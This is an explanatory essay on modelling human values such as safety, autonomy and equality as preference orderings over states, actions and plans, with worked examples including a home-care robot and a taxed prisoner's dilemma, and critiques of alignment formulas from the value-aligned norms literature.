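# Modelling values as preferences over states, actions and plans, and how their grounding changes with context

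## What does it mean to model a value as a preference?

Values such as fairness, safety and privacy are general ideas of what is worth having or doing, which people use to judge particular situations and acts. To model a value as a preference is to rank those situations or acts by that value alone. Given any two, the ranking shows which is better in that respect. Researchers who design software agents build such models because an agent has to choose between particular acts rather than abstract values. They take their account of values largely from social psychology and their theory of rankings from logic and economics.

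The psychologists Schwartz and Bilsky (1987), in *Toward A Universal Psychological Structure of Human Values*, picked out five features that earlier definitions of values had in common. A value

1. is a concept or belief,
2. concerns desirable end states or behaviours,
3. transcends specific situations,
4. guides how people select or evaluate behaviour and events,
5. has a rank of importance among the person's other values.

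Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, used these features to separate values from needs and attitudes, so that security and independence count as values but thirst and a liking for blue ties do not. Schwartz (2022) lists six features, adding a link to feeling and replacing the clause about end states and behaviours with one about desirable goals that motivate action. The older wording is more useful for writing values as rankings because it covers two things that a value can rank: how the world turns out and how someone acts.

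Other writers made the same distinction. The psychologist Milton Rokeach sorted values into desirable end states, such as pleasure and self-respect, and preferable ways of behaving, such as politeness and courage (summarised in Steinert's *Psychology and Value*, 2023). His definition was also comparative, since holding a value meant believing that an end state or way of behaving is preferable to its opposite. In logic, Georg Henrik von Wright distinguished preferences between states of affairs from preferences over means or methods (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Preference Logic*, 2025). Sierra, Osman and colleagues therefore formalise an old idea in *Value alignment* (2021) when they define values as preferences over behaviour or over states of the world.

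The claim that values transcend situations is harder to reconcile with modelling a value as a ranking of particular states, actions or plans. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) describes an app through which people ask each other for everyday help. A community of single mothers took fairness to mean a balance of give and take, so that nobody keeps asking without offering. A community that supports older people rejected that meaning because the older people mostly ask for help and rarely volunteer. It took fairness to mean dividing the work evenly among the helpers. The two communities would therefore rank the same week of requests and favours differently.

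Psychologists have studied a problem that looks similar. Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, ask how a value can be general and yet affect behaviour only when something in the situation activates it. They separate a person's standing priorities from the importance a value has for that person at a given moment. Someone who prizes benevolence does not act benevolently all day, but is quick to notice occasions for it. This explains why a value's importance rises and falls, but not why fairness requires different things in the two communities.

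### A robot, a patient and a pill

In a constructed example, a home-care robot has to get a patient to take a pill at lunchtime. It can offer the pill openly, and the patient may swallow it or refuse. Or it can hide the pill in the food, and the patient swallows it without knowing. The robot serves two values, safety (the patient gets the medicine) and autonomy (the patient decides whether to take it).

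Lunch can end in three ways:

- **Accepted**: the patient has swallowed the pill and chose to.
- **Hidden**: the patient has swallowed the pill and had no say.
- **Refused**: the patient chose not to swallow the pill.

### Orders, gaps and numbers

A *preference relation* compares pairs of items and gives, for each pair it covers, which is at least as good as the other. The usual symbol is ≽. Two more comparisons follow from it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* sets out. A is strictly better than B, written A ≻ B, when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. A and B tie, written A ∼ B, when both hold. For the robot's two values, a natural way to fill this in is:

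- by safety: Accepted ∼ Hidden ≻ Refused
- by autonomy: Accepted ∼ Refused ≻ Hidden

Each line is a *weak order*, meaning it is transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C) and compares every pair, with ties allowed.

Now suppose that someone cautious combines the two lines, and counts one ending as at least as good as another only when both values agree. Accepted beats Hidden, because the two tie on safety and autonomy favours Accepted. Accepted beats Refused for the mirror-image reason. Between Hidden and Refused the values pull in opposite directions, and the cautious rule gives no verdict. The result is a *partial order*: still transitive, but with a pair left uncompared. (Logicians often reserve that name for relations that also forbid ties between different items. The looser sense suits values better, since two acts can easily be equally safe.)

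A missing comparison differs from a tie, as the philosopher Ruth Chang's small-improvement argument, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows. Suppose Hidden came with a slight extra benefit, such as a nicer lunch. If Hidden and Refused had been exactly tied, the nicer lunch should make Hidden the better option. If a carer still cannot rank the two, they were not tied.

Transitivity can also fail, which matters when a value depends on something measurable. The encyclopedia's example is a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so each pair ties, but the first and last cups taste clearly different. The robot has the same problem with delay, because no single second makes the pill less safe but a full day does. One fix is to count A as better than B only when A's score exceeds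 B's by more than some threshold δ.

Scores come in through *numerical representation*. A function u represents a preference relation when, for every pair,

A ≽ B if and only if u(A) ≥ u(B).

A function of this kind is an *alignment function* for a value when it represents that value's ranking. Scores of 1, 1 and 0 for Accepted, Hidden and Refused represent the safety ranking, and so do scores of 40, 40 and 7. Only the order of the numbers matters, so the gap of 33 between 40 and 7 does not measure an amount of safety. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that many functions can also represent an agent's overall ranking across several values. To give the gaps meaning, decision theorists also need comparisons between lotteries over the items.

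For a finite set of items, an exact numerical representation exists if and only if the relation is a weak order. Some weak orders on infinite sets have no such representation; the economist Gérard Debreu gave an example in 1954, a ranking in which one dimension always takes priority over another. With a partial order, A can still get a higher number than B whenever A ≻ B, but a higher number no longer implies a preference. The cautious ranking fits the scores 2, 1, 0 for Accepted, Hidden and Refused, and it fits 2, 0, 1 just as well. These scores put Hidden and Refused in opposite orders, so someone who picks one set and forgets where it came from has decided between safety and autonomy without noticing. This is a good practical reason to treat the comparison as basic and derive the numbers from it. Economics arrived at the same order of explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia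 of Philosophy, the utility function in the theories of Frank Ramsey and of von Neumann and Morgenstern is there to reflect a preference ordering.

A ranking still captures less than a value does in at least two respects. Steinert reports a remark by Schwartz that the theory is about what is *desirable* and that preference is only implicit in it. Unlike "better", "desirable" can describe one thing without comparing it to another. The safety ranking puts Hidden above Refused but does not show whether either is acceptable. Philosophers have tried to define "good" in terms of "better", for instance as "better than its own negation" or "better than something neutral". These two definitions do not always pick out the same things, so a modeller who needs a line between acceptable and unacceptable has to supply a baseline from outside the ranking.

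A bare ranking also lacks reasons. People cite their values to justify what they do, and "because I preferred it" justifies very little. Von Wright's distinction between intrinsic preferences, which rest on taste alone, and extrinsic preferences, which rest on reasons, suggests a way to add them. Logicians now often use models with two layers, one for the reasons (priorities, properties of the objects, or values) and one for the preferences that follow from them. In such a model, the safety ranking and the autonomy ranking belong to the layer of reasons, and the robot's overall preference follows from them.

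### States, actions, histories and plans

Each way the lunch can end is a state. A *state* is a description of the world at one moment, as detailed as the model allows. In the robot case, it records whether the patient has swallowed the pill and whether the patient has decided anything about it. In the state before lunch, Start, the pill is still in its box and the patient has decided nothing. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, here offer or hide. A *transition* consists of a state, the action taken in it and the state that results. Sierra and colleagues describe a world by listing its possible states, the available actions and the transitions that can occur. The robot's world contains the transitions (Start, offer, Accepted), (Start, offer, Refused) and (Start, hide, Hidden). If the robot may try again after a refusal, it also contains (Refused, offer, Accepted), (Refused,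 offer, Refused) and (Refused, hide, Hidden).

Transitions chain together when each begins in the state where the previous one ended. The resulting sequence of states and actions is a *history*, which other authors call a path or a trajectory. Two histories of the lunch are

- Start, hide, Hidden
- Start, offer, Refused, hide, Hidden

Both histories end in the same state because the state description doesn't record that the patient once refused. Many people would still think the longer history is worse for autonomy, since the robot asked the patient and then overrode the refusal. We can express that opinion by ranking whole histories, but not by ranking only final states.

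A *plan* is a sequence of actions that an agent may carry out, such as "offer, then hide". Carrying out a plan from a given starting state produces a history. If the patient is certain to refuse the first offer, "offer, then hide" produces the longer of the two histories above. If the patient might accept, more than one history is possible, so any ranking of plans has to specify how to treat chance.

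### Goals, norms and value systems

Everyday speech doesn't clearly separate values from several related concepts, including goals. In planning research, a *goal* is a condition that a state either meets or fails to meet, such as "the patient has swallowed the pill". Accepted and Hidden both meet this goal, and once the robot reaches either state, the goal gives it no further guidance. A value continues to apply. The psychologist Kurt Lewin's example, which Steinert quotes, is that a person does not try to "reach" fairness, although fairness guides what the person does. Schwartz defines values as goals too, but as a special kind that applies across situations. Lewin's distinction is the one that matters for modelling, because a goal only divides states into successes and failures, while a value can also rank the successes.

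A *norm* is a rule that permits, requires or forbids an action under stated conditions, such as "Never put medicine in food without telling the patient." This norm names a specific act, and according to Schwartz, such specificity distinguishes norms and attitudes from values. Autonomy is a value that gives a reason to adopt the norm, but someone could accept the value and still think the norm too blunt.

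A *value system* is the way an agent or a group ranks or weighs several values against each other. Suppose two carers both accept the safety ranking and the autonomy ranking given above. One puts safety first and uses autonomy only to break ties, which gives Accepted ≻ Hidden ≻ Refused. The other puts autonomy first and gets Accepted ≻ Refused ≻ Hidden. They agree about each value and about the best ending, but disagree about what to do when a patient says no.

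Psychologists and computer scientists use "value system" to mean different things. For Schwartz, it is an ordering of the values themselves by importance. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025), an agent's value system is a weak order over the items of choice, derived from one weak order per value. Getting from an order of values to an order of items requires a combining rule, and every such rule has drawbacks. Strict priority always produces a weak order, but it lets a trivial gain in the leading value outweigh any loss in the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more general problem, familiar from voting theory, which is that no rule meets four plausible-looking conditions and also guarantees a complete and transitive result.

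People may not have a complete order of importance among their values to begin with. Schwartz's survey asks respondents to rate each value separately, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). It uses ratings instead of rankings partly to avoid forcing respondents to compare values they may find incommensurable, such as health and social order. But because the ratings share a scale, an analyst can still compare health with social order even where the respondent would not.

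### Grounding

The two rankings that both carers started from come from the values' groundings. A value's *grounding* makes the abstract value concrete in a given setting. It consists of the features that count towards the value in that setting and the ordering that those features give. A *feature* is a measurable aspect of a state, action or history.

In the robot case, the grounding of safety uses one feature, whether the patient has swallowed the pill, and ranks states where the patient has swallowed it above states where the patient has not. The grounding of autonomy uses whether the patient made the decision. Osman and d'Inverno use "grounding" for a property that a program can check, while *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* uses it for the set of orderings alone.

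Computational work often assumes that people share groundings and differ in their value systems. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this assumption when it defines a society's value system as one social grounding and several value systems, with each agent assigned to one of those systems. A shared grounding is useful because two people's priorities are hard to compare unless they mean the same thing by "safety". The example of the two carers stipulates a shared grounding, but the single mothers and the volunteers who support older people lack one, because they disagree about which features make an exchange fair. Fairness can still transcend situations if it is more general than any one of its groundings, but we would then have to explain what the two communities share besides the word.

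## How can a value be written as a preference over states of the world?

Sierra and colleagues write values as preferences over states because they take a consequentialist view, in which a value's worth lies in the outcomes of the actions that serve it. Their model, first presented at a workshop in 2019, scores how much better one state is than another according to a given value, and averages those scores to judge a norm, or rule of behaviour. Researchers often use functions for how far a norm promotes a value without defining them mathematically, and *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* cites this model as an exception.

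### A graded preference between two states

The model starts from states, actions and transitions, and adds a function Prf. The function takes two states, an agent and a value, and returns a number from −1 to 1. For a fixed agent and value, Prf(s, s′) is how much the agent prefers s′ to s according to that value. A positive number means s′ is better, a negative number means it is worse, and 0 means the two are equally good. For the home-care robot, a carer might set Prf(Refused, Hidden) at 0.9 for safety and at −0.7 for autonomy.

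Unlike the relation ≽, Prf expresses degrees of preference. It also returns a number for every pair of states, so any two states can be compared. On Sileno and Zurek's (2026) account in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, value assessments need no numerical scale and may give only a partial order.

The numbers have to come from somewhere, and Sierra and colleagues tie them to properties of the states. Each value v has a set of relevant properties Φ. For equality between men and women, Φ includes equal salaries and equal parental leave, but not whether engineers earn between €40,000 and €50,000. The preference then depends only on how far each state satisfies those properties:

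Prf(s, s′) = f(P(s ⊨ Φ), P(s′ ⊨ Φ))

Here P(s ⊨ Φ) is the degree to which s satisfies Φ. Sierra and colleagues do not specify P or f, so this equation limits what a preference can depend on but does not determine the preference. Two states that satisfy Φ to the same degree are interchangeable, even if one has equal pay and the other has equal leave.

### Several values and several people

Sierra and colleagues also combine graded preferences, over values and over agents, and they allow either step to come first. Averaging gives the same result both ways, but other rules may not. In a constructed case, two carers compare the present lunch routine with a proposed one:

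| | Safety | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| First carer | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Second carer | −0.4 | 0.8 |

Suppose the carers combine values by taking the lower number, so that neither value is sacrificed, and combine people's views by averaging. If each carer combines the values first, both get −0.4, and the average is also −0.4. If they first average their views on each value, they get 0.2 for both safety and autonomy, so the result is 0.2. The carers therefore reject the new routine in the first case and adopt it in the second, even though their opinions and the two rules are the same.

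Two rules *commute*, as *Aggregation operators and commuting* uses the term, when the order in which they are applied doesn't change the result. Marichal (2009), in *Aggregation functions for decision making*, defines a related property of a single rule. A rule is *bisymmetric* if applying it to each row of a table and then to the results gives the same number as starting with the columns. The average and the minimum are both bisymmetric. *Sugeno Integrals and the Commutation Problem* reports that, in one family of cautious and optimistic rules, two rules commute when both are cautious or both are optimistic, but not when one is cautious and the other optimistic. For example, taking the minimum over values and the maximum over carers in the table above gives −0.4 in one order and 0.8 in the other.

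The order in which we combine values and people affects the result. Combining each person's values first respects their own trade-offs but never produces a shared view of safety. If we combine people's views of each value first, we get that shared view but lose track of who held which opinion, so we can no longer apply each carer's own weights if they weigh safety and autonomy differently. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) drops the assumption that a society needs a single result and computes several agreements for different groups.

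Averaging also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, which a ranking alone does not determine. When only the order of the scores matters, Marichal would allow only rules based on comparisons, such as the median. Anyone who averages Prf over the two carers assumes that a difference of 0.4 is equally large for both.

### How well a norm fits a value

Sierra and colleagues use Prf mainly to judge norms. In their model, applying a norm changes the world's transitions. Without an income tax, payday takes a worker from a state with x euros to one with x plus the salary. A 20% tax replaces that transition with one to x plus 0.8 times the salary. A norm fits a value if the paths (histories) that exist under the norm tend to lead to better states. The alignment of a norm with a value is the average preference per transition:

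Algn = (sum of Prf(s, s′) over every transition of every path) ÷ (total number of those transitions)

A positive result means the norm serves the value, and a negative result means the norm works against it. Subtracting one norm's alignment from another's gives their *relative alignment*. Since nobody can list every path in a large world, Sierra and colleagues estimate the average from a random sample of paths of fixed length. They also assume all transitions are equally likely, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

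Their worked example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players, α and β, cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 6, and if both defect, each earns 3. If only one defects, the defector earns 9 and the other nothing. A state (x, y) records what α and β have earned so far. The example compares three norms:

- no tax
- an incremental tax, which takes nothing from a gain of 3, takes 3 from a gain of 6 and takes 5 from a gain of 9
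- a fixed tax of one third

The value is equality, and α may understand it in any of four ways. Let I(s) = |x − y| / max{x, y} be the inequality of a state, let g = (x′ − x) / max{x, x′} be α's relative gain in a transition, and let h be β's. The last column of the table gives the score under each reading for the transition from (6, 6) to (15, 6), which occurs when α defects and β cooperates after a round of mutual cooperation.

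| What α prefers | Prf(s, s′) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| More equality | I(s) − I(s′) | −0.6 |
| More equality, provided α's own gain is not lower | (1 − I(s′)) · g | 0.24 |
| More personal gain, provided equality is not lower | (g − h) / 2 | 0.3 |
| More personal gain, regardless of equality | g | 0.6 |

Only the first formula treats exploiting β as bad for equality. The formula (g − h) / 2 doesn't match its description, because its score is positive in this transition even though inequality rises from 0 to 0.6. Once both players have earned something, its sign depends only on whether x/y goes up or down, so α scores well just by pulling ahead. The last formula measures only self-interest. That is harmless in a demonstration, but the model doesn't require a function to match the value it is named after.

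Sierra and colleagues sampled 20,000 games of ten rounds, with each player either repeating one action or choosing at random. Under the first reading, the incremental tax ranked first whenever one player's action was fixed, and the other two norms tied for second. Under the two mixed readings, all three norms tied, except that the incremental tax ranked first when α chose at random and β always defected. Under pure self-interest, having no tax always ranked first or tied for first. When both players chose at random, the norms tied under every reading.

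One of these results is hard to reproduce from the formulas. For a self-interested α who always cooperates against a random β, Sierra and colleagues rank no tax first, the fixed tax second and the incremental tax last. But α's gain in a good round is always 6 with no tax, 4 with the fixed tax and 3 with the incremental tax. If both players start with nothing, the first such gain scores 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3, whatever its size, so the three norms tie. The reported order must come from a different starting point, some other detail of the program or sampling noise.

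### The graded preference need not be an ordering

The definition requires only that Prf stay between −1 and 1, but an ordering requires more. If s′ is better than s, then s is worse than s′, so Prf should be *antisymmetric*, meaning that swapping the two states flips the sign: Prf(s, s′) = −Prf(s′, s). The second formula in the table lacks this property. From (6, 6) to (9, 0), it gives (1 − 1) · 1/3 = 0, which makes the states equally good. For the reverse step, it gives (1 − 0) · (−1/3) = −1/3, which makes (6, 6) worse. Earnings never fall in this game, so the reverse step never happens, but Prf is supposed to cover every pair of states.

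Montes and Sierra (2020), in *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, use an equality preference that looks only at the later state:

Prf(s, s′) = 1 − 2|x′ − y′| / (x′ + y′)

By this formula, (3, 3) scores 1 over (6, 6) and (6, 6) scores 1 over (3, 3), so although it is a sensible measure of equality, it does not compare two states. Montes and Sierra chose it because their players start out equal and they wanted to track any disparity that arises later.

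Transitivity can also fail, even when reversing a comparison flips its sign as it should. Suppose Prf(Refused, Hidden), Prf(Hidden, Accepted) and Prf(Accepted, Refused) are all 0.5, and each reverse comparison is −0.5. Every number is within range, yet Hidden is better than Refused, Accepted is better than Hidden, and Refused is better than Accepted. No ending is best, and an agent that could keep cycling through them would gain 0.5 at every step without ever improving the world. Making Prf depend on state properties doesn't prevent this, because f can be any function.

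The obvious repair is to give each single state a score u and define the preference as a difference:

Prf(s, s′) = u(s′) − u(s)

If the scores lie between 0 and 1, their differences stay within the range of Prf. Prf is now antisymmetric, the states form a weak order, and u is an alignment function for the value. The first formula in the table has this form, with u(s) = 1 − I(s).

### Why a near-disaster can count for nothing

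The repair has a price. Take a path through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ and add up the preferences along it:

(u(s₁) − u(s₀)) + (u(s₂) − u(s₁)) + … + (u(sₙ) − u(sₙ₋₁)) = u(sₙ) − u(s₀)

The score of each state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels out. The path's alignment is therefore the last state's score minus the first state's, divided by the number of steps.

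This explains some of the prisoner's dilemma results. Suppose α always defects and β cooperates in five rounds out of ten. Without a tax, the game ends at (60, 15), with an inequality of 45/60 = 0.75. The fixed tax shrinks every gain by a third, so the game ends at (40, 10) with the same inequality. The incremental tax leads to (35, 15) and an inequality of about 0.57. If the players start out equal, the average change in equality per round is −0.075 with no tax or the fixed tax and about −0.057 with the incremental tax. All three are negative because no tax can improve on perfect equality, so the best-aligned norm is the one that reduces equality least.

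Ignoring the intermediate states may be acceptable when the value is equality of final wealth, but it usually isn't when the value is safety. Suppose one patient nearly chokes and then recovers, so their safety over three moments is 0.8, 0.1 and 0.8, while another patient's safety stays at 0.8. The changes are −0.7 and +0.7 for the first patient, and 0 and 0 for the second. Both sums are 0, so the model ranks the two histories as equally safe.

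Adding up levels instead of changes separates the two patients. If we leave out the starting state, which both share, the first gets 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 and the second 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also adds levels, assuming that a road trip's alignment with a value is the sum of the scores of its road segments. But sums of levels grow with the length of the path, so a long enough stay at 0.3 scores higher than a short one at 0.8. Averaging the levels avoids this and gives 0.45 for the first patient and 0.8 for the second.

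Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, apply the average of changes to a car that can be in one of three states, Safe, Unsafe or Accident. Under the norm "always drive slow" the car stays in Safe, nothing changes, and the norm's alignment with safety is 0. Under "drive fast when safe" the car can drop by 0.2 to Unsafe and by a further 0.4 to Accident, and the average comes to about −0.22. The slow norm wins, as it should. But a norm that kept the car permanently in Unsafe would also score 0, since nothing would change there either. (Barez and Torr average within each path before averaging over paths, so a short path counts as much as a long one. Sierra and colleagues pool all the transitions, which gives long paths more weight. With paths of equal length the two methods agree.)

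Sierra and colleagues mention some alternatives to the plain average, such as giving states in the distant future more weight. If we do this by weighting later changes more heavily, the terms no longer cancel, but the result gets worse. With double weight on the second step, the patient who nearly choked scores −0.7 + 1.4 = 0.7 and beats the one who was never in danger. Montes and Sierra mention discounting later steps instead, which lowers the near-disaster's score, but only slightly. With a weight of 0.9 on the second step, it is −0.7 + 0.63 = −0.07. Another suggestion is to look at the variance of the preferences along a path. Variance separates these two patients, but it is the same for a patient who is briefly in danger (0.8, 0.1, 0.8) and one who is briefly out of it (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), even though most people would consider the second much worse off.

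### Later uses of the model

In the same paper, Montes and Sierra use alignment to study how agents with different values affect each other. An *alignment equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no agent can improve its own alignment by changing strategy alone. In their prisoner's dilemma without taxes, each player cooperates with a fixed probability. If both players care about equality, every pair of equal probabilities is an equilibrium. If α cares about personal gain and β about equality, the only equilibrium is that both always defect, because α gains by defecting whatever β does, and β must then defect to keep their earnings equal. If both always cooperated, α would be better off and β would do just as well.

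In their later paper, *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2022) score each state on its own, from −1 to 1, instead of comparing two states. They define a norm's alignment as the expected score of the final state. For paths with the same start and the same length, this ranks norms exactly as the sum of changes does, because the intermediate states cancel out of that sum. They note that one could instead score every state on a path and take the average or the minimum. Taking the minimum would give the path of the patient who nearly choked a score of 0.1 and the other patient's path 0.8.

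Their test case is a simulated society of 200 agents, ten of whom try to evade taxes. A search program adjusts the tax rates, the redistribution of the proceeds, the chance of catching evaders and the fine, and looks for the settings with the best outcome after ten steps. Equality is high when the Gini index, a standard measure of how unequally wealth is spread, is low. Fairness is high when the evaders end up in the poorest fifth. The search produced four sets of norms:

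| What the search maximised | Alignment with equality | Alignment with fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| The product of the two scores | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| The lower of the two alignments | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Under the best norms for equality, most of the evaders become the richest members of the society. The best norms for fairness also impoverish many agents who paid their taxes. The best result for the product was 0.66, which isn't directly comparable with 0.95 and 0.93 because a product of two numbers between 0 and 1 is never larger than either of them.

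The last row of the table raises the carers' problem again. Montes and Sierra take the expected score for each value and then the lower of the two. Taking the lower score in each final state and then the expectation generally gives a different result. Suppose some norms lead to scores of 1 for equality and 0 for fairness half the time, and the reverse the other half. Both expected scores are 0.5, so Montes and Sierra's method gives 0.5, but the lower score in every outcome is 0, so the other method gives 0. Whether such norms are a good compromise depends on whether a society has to do well by both values at once or only on average.

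Riad, Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023) also search for norms that serve several values at once, in societies whose agents differ from one another.

### Thresholds instead of comparisons

Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024), in *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, share the idea that agents act to bring about states that fit their values better. But they start with propositions, the individual facts that may hold in a state, instead of comparing states. Each agent has a *value profile*, which gives every value a weight that serves as a minimum standard. The agent also gives each proposition a weight under each value. A proposition is acceptable if its weight meets the minimum for every value that bears on it.

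In their example, the agent's standard is a weight of at least 1 for value Q and at least 2 for value P. Proposition p1 has a weight of 2 for Q but only 1 for P, so it fails. Proposition p4 has 1 for Q and 3 for P, so it passes, as do p2 and p3. A surplus on one value cannot make up for a shortfall on another. For example, if "the patient had no say" falls below a carer's standard for autonomy, no gain in safety makes it acceptable.

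Wyner and colleagues build this test into STRIPS, a planning language from 1971. In STRIPS, a state is the set of propositions that are true in it. An action has four lists: the propositions that must be true beforehand, those that must be false beforehand, those the action makes true and those it makes false. They add a rule that an action may make only acceptable propositions true.

Suppose p1 and p2 hold, p1 is unacceptable, and the agent wants p4. One action replaces p1 with p3, and another adds p3 but leaves p1 in place. Once p3 holds, a further action adds p4. Both routes to p4 obey the rule, but the second ends in a state that still contains p1. The rule does exclude an action that would add p1 along with p4. Wyner and colleagues also define a stricter version, in which an action must remove any unacceptable proposition that it requires beforehand. This version still allows the second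 route, because neither of its actions requires p1.

The thresholds separate acceptable states from unacceptable ones, which a ranking alone does not do. Philosophers call this kind of consequentialism *satisficing* because it requires outcomes that are good enough rather than the best. Wyner and colleagues consider this an advantage over models that attach values to transitions and test only whether a transition promotes a value. One beer may promote happiness while eight do not, and it is hard to identify when there is already enough by testing only for promotion. The disadvantage is that the framework doesn't rank the acceptable states, so it gives no reason to choose between two plans that both meet the thresholds, even if one leads to a much better result. Sileno and Zurek make the more general point that an agent that maximises a value can be replaced with one that merely avoids actions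 below a minimum, but that this loses information.

Under this rule, if "the patient is in danger" is unacceptable, the agent can no longer take an action that makes it true, even if the next action would make it false again. However, whether the rule prevents this depends on how the modeller words the facts. The rule only restricts what an action makes true, so it allows an action that makes "the patient is out of danger" false.

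## When does a value attach to the action and not to its result?

Accepted and Hidden are different states only because the state description records whether the patient had a say. If it recorded only whether the patient has swallowed the pill, both lunches would end in the same state, Swallowed, through the transitions (Start, offer, Swallowed) and (Start, hide, Swallowed). A ranking of states could still represent safety, because the two lunches are equally safe, but it could no longer express that offering the pill is better for autonomy than hiding it. Sierra and colleagues' Prf couldn't express this either, because both lunches consist of the same pair of states and differ only in what the robot did.

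### Labels on transitions

Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *States, Goals and Values*, study software agents that justify an action by citing the goal it achieves and the value it promotes. In their model, the world moves from one state to the next through a *joint action*, which contains one action for every agent. A function δ labels each move as promoting a given value (+), demoting it (−) or leaving it unaffected (=). The label can depend on the starting state. For example, ending up with $100 promotes wealth only if the agent had less before.

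One of their examples has two trains, one eastbound and one westbound, on separate tracks that share a narrow tunnel. Each train is away from the tunnel, waiting to enter it or inside it, and at every step it either moves or idles. If both are inside, they crash. A train promotes Progress by moving, and a crash demotes Safety. When both trains are waiting, the eastbound train faces these possibilities:

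| Eastbound | Westbound | Progress (eastbound) | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| move | move | + | − |
| move | idle | + | = |
| idle | move | = | = |
| idle | idle | = | = |

Progress gives each train a reason to move, and Safety gives it a reason to idle because the other train might move too. If both trains rank Safety above Progress, they wait forever. Atkinson and Bench-Capon then change what counts as Progress for the eastbound train, so that moving promotes it only when it is safe to enter. The eastbound train now has no argument for entering until the westbound train is away. If the westbound train can rely on this, it can go first.

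Progress can be judged from states alone in this world, although it looks like a value that attaches to actions because a train promotes it simply by moving. A train that moves always changes position and a train that idles never does, so the states before and after show which trains moved. The model depends on this, because δ takes only those two states and the value as inputs. In the later journal version, *States, goals and values*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon add that a label may rest on an action's intrinsic value. But two actions that lead from the same state to the same state must still share a label, so offering the pill and hiding it would get the same label for autonomy. Making the joint action a further input to δ solves this problem, because hiding can then get − and offering can get =.

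### Scores for doing and for skipping

In *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, Serramia and colleagues score actions without considering the resulting state. They pair each action with the conditions that make it possible, such as cleaning up garbage when there is garbage in the way. For a value v, each action a gets two scores between −1 and 1. α⁺(a) measures how praiseworthy it is to perform the action, and α⁻(a) measures how praiseworthy it is to skip it. Negative scores mean blame. The product of the two scores must not be positive, so performing and skipping an action can't both be praiseworthy or both be blameworthy.

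The example is a game in which agents walk from one point to another and find garbage along the way:

| Action | Civility: do | Civility: skip | Timeliness: do | Timeliness: skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean up garbage in the way | 0.8 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Clean up all garbage in sight | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Kick garbage out of the way | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Cleaning up someone else's garbage is good for civility, but an agent who doesn't do it isn't to blame. A single score per action could not represent both judgments.

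The scores for actions then determine the scores for norms. An obligation promotes a value to the degree (α⁺(a) − α⁻(a)) / 2. A prohibition gets the same number with the opposite sign, and a permission gets some fraction of the obligation's score (here, all of it). Civility ranks above timeliness in this society, so it has a weight of 2 and timeliness a weight of 1. An obligation to clean up garbage that is in the way scores highest, at 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3. An obligation to clean up everything in sight scores 0, and a permission to kick garbage aside scores −1.

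A model can score an action directly even when the value attaches to the action's results. Serramia and colleagues give kicking the garbage a low score for civility because it could spill the garbage, block someone's path or hurt them. The score therefore summarises results that the model leaves out. One way to test whether a value attaches to the action itself is to keep the action and change its results. If an agent could kick the garbage straight into a bin, the objection from civility would mostly disappear. But a robot that hides a pill in a patient's lunch takes the decision away from the patient, even if the patient enjoys the lunch and never finds out.

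### Promoting a value and honouring it

Even when a value attaches to actions, we can still ask whose actions an agent should care about. In *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability*, Pettit (2000) distinguishes promoting a pattern of behaviour, which means bringing about as much of it as possible overall, from instantiating it in one's own behaviour, which Pettit had earlier called *honouring* it. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2009) summarises the earlier work as saying that consequentialists think we should promote the good, while deontologists think we should honour it.

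Pettit describes two kinds of pacifist. One refuses to use violence even if refusing leads to more violence overall. The other wants as little violence as possible and would fight a war to end all wars. The two kinds often agree in practice. The Quakers and Bertrand Russell, for example, both opposed the First World War, but they disagreed about the Second. Similarly, a robot that promotes autonomy would hide one pill if this prevented other robots from hiding five, but a robot that honours autonomy would not.

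Both robots can use the same scores for actions. The first adds up the scores of everyone's actions, while the second considers only the scores of its own. Pettit assumes that anything we can honour can also be promoted, but doubts the reverse. For instance, it is hard to see how someone could instantiate the preservation of an uninhabited wilderness in their own behaviour.

### Outcomes that include the choice

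In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, the economist Sen (1997) argues that preferences can depend on the process of choice, including who chooses. Sen distinguishes the *culmination outcome*, what people end up with, from the *comprehensive outcome*, which also includes how they came to have it. Swallowed is a culmination outcome, while Accepted and Hidden each include part of the process.

Sen illustrates the distinction with table manners. A diner who would like an apple takes one when the basket holds two, but declines when only one is left. If the outcomes are just "an apple" and "no apple", the diner seems to prefer an apple in one case and no apple in the other, and no single ranking fits both choices. Comprehensive outcomes also include how the choice was made, so the diner can consistently rank "one of two apples" above "no apple" and "no apple" above "the last apple". The same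 diner might happily eat the last apple if the host served it, which shows that it can also matter who chooses.

### Writing the action into the state

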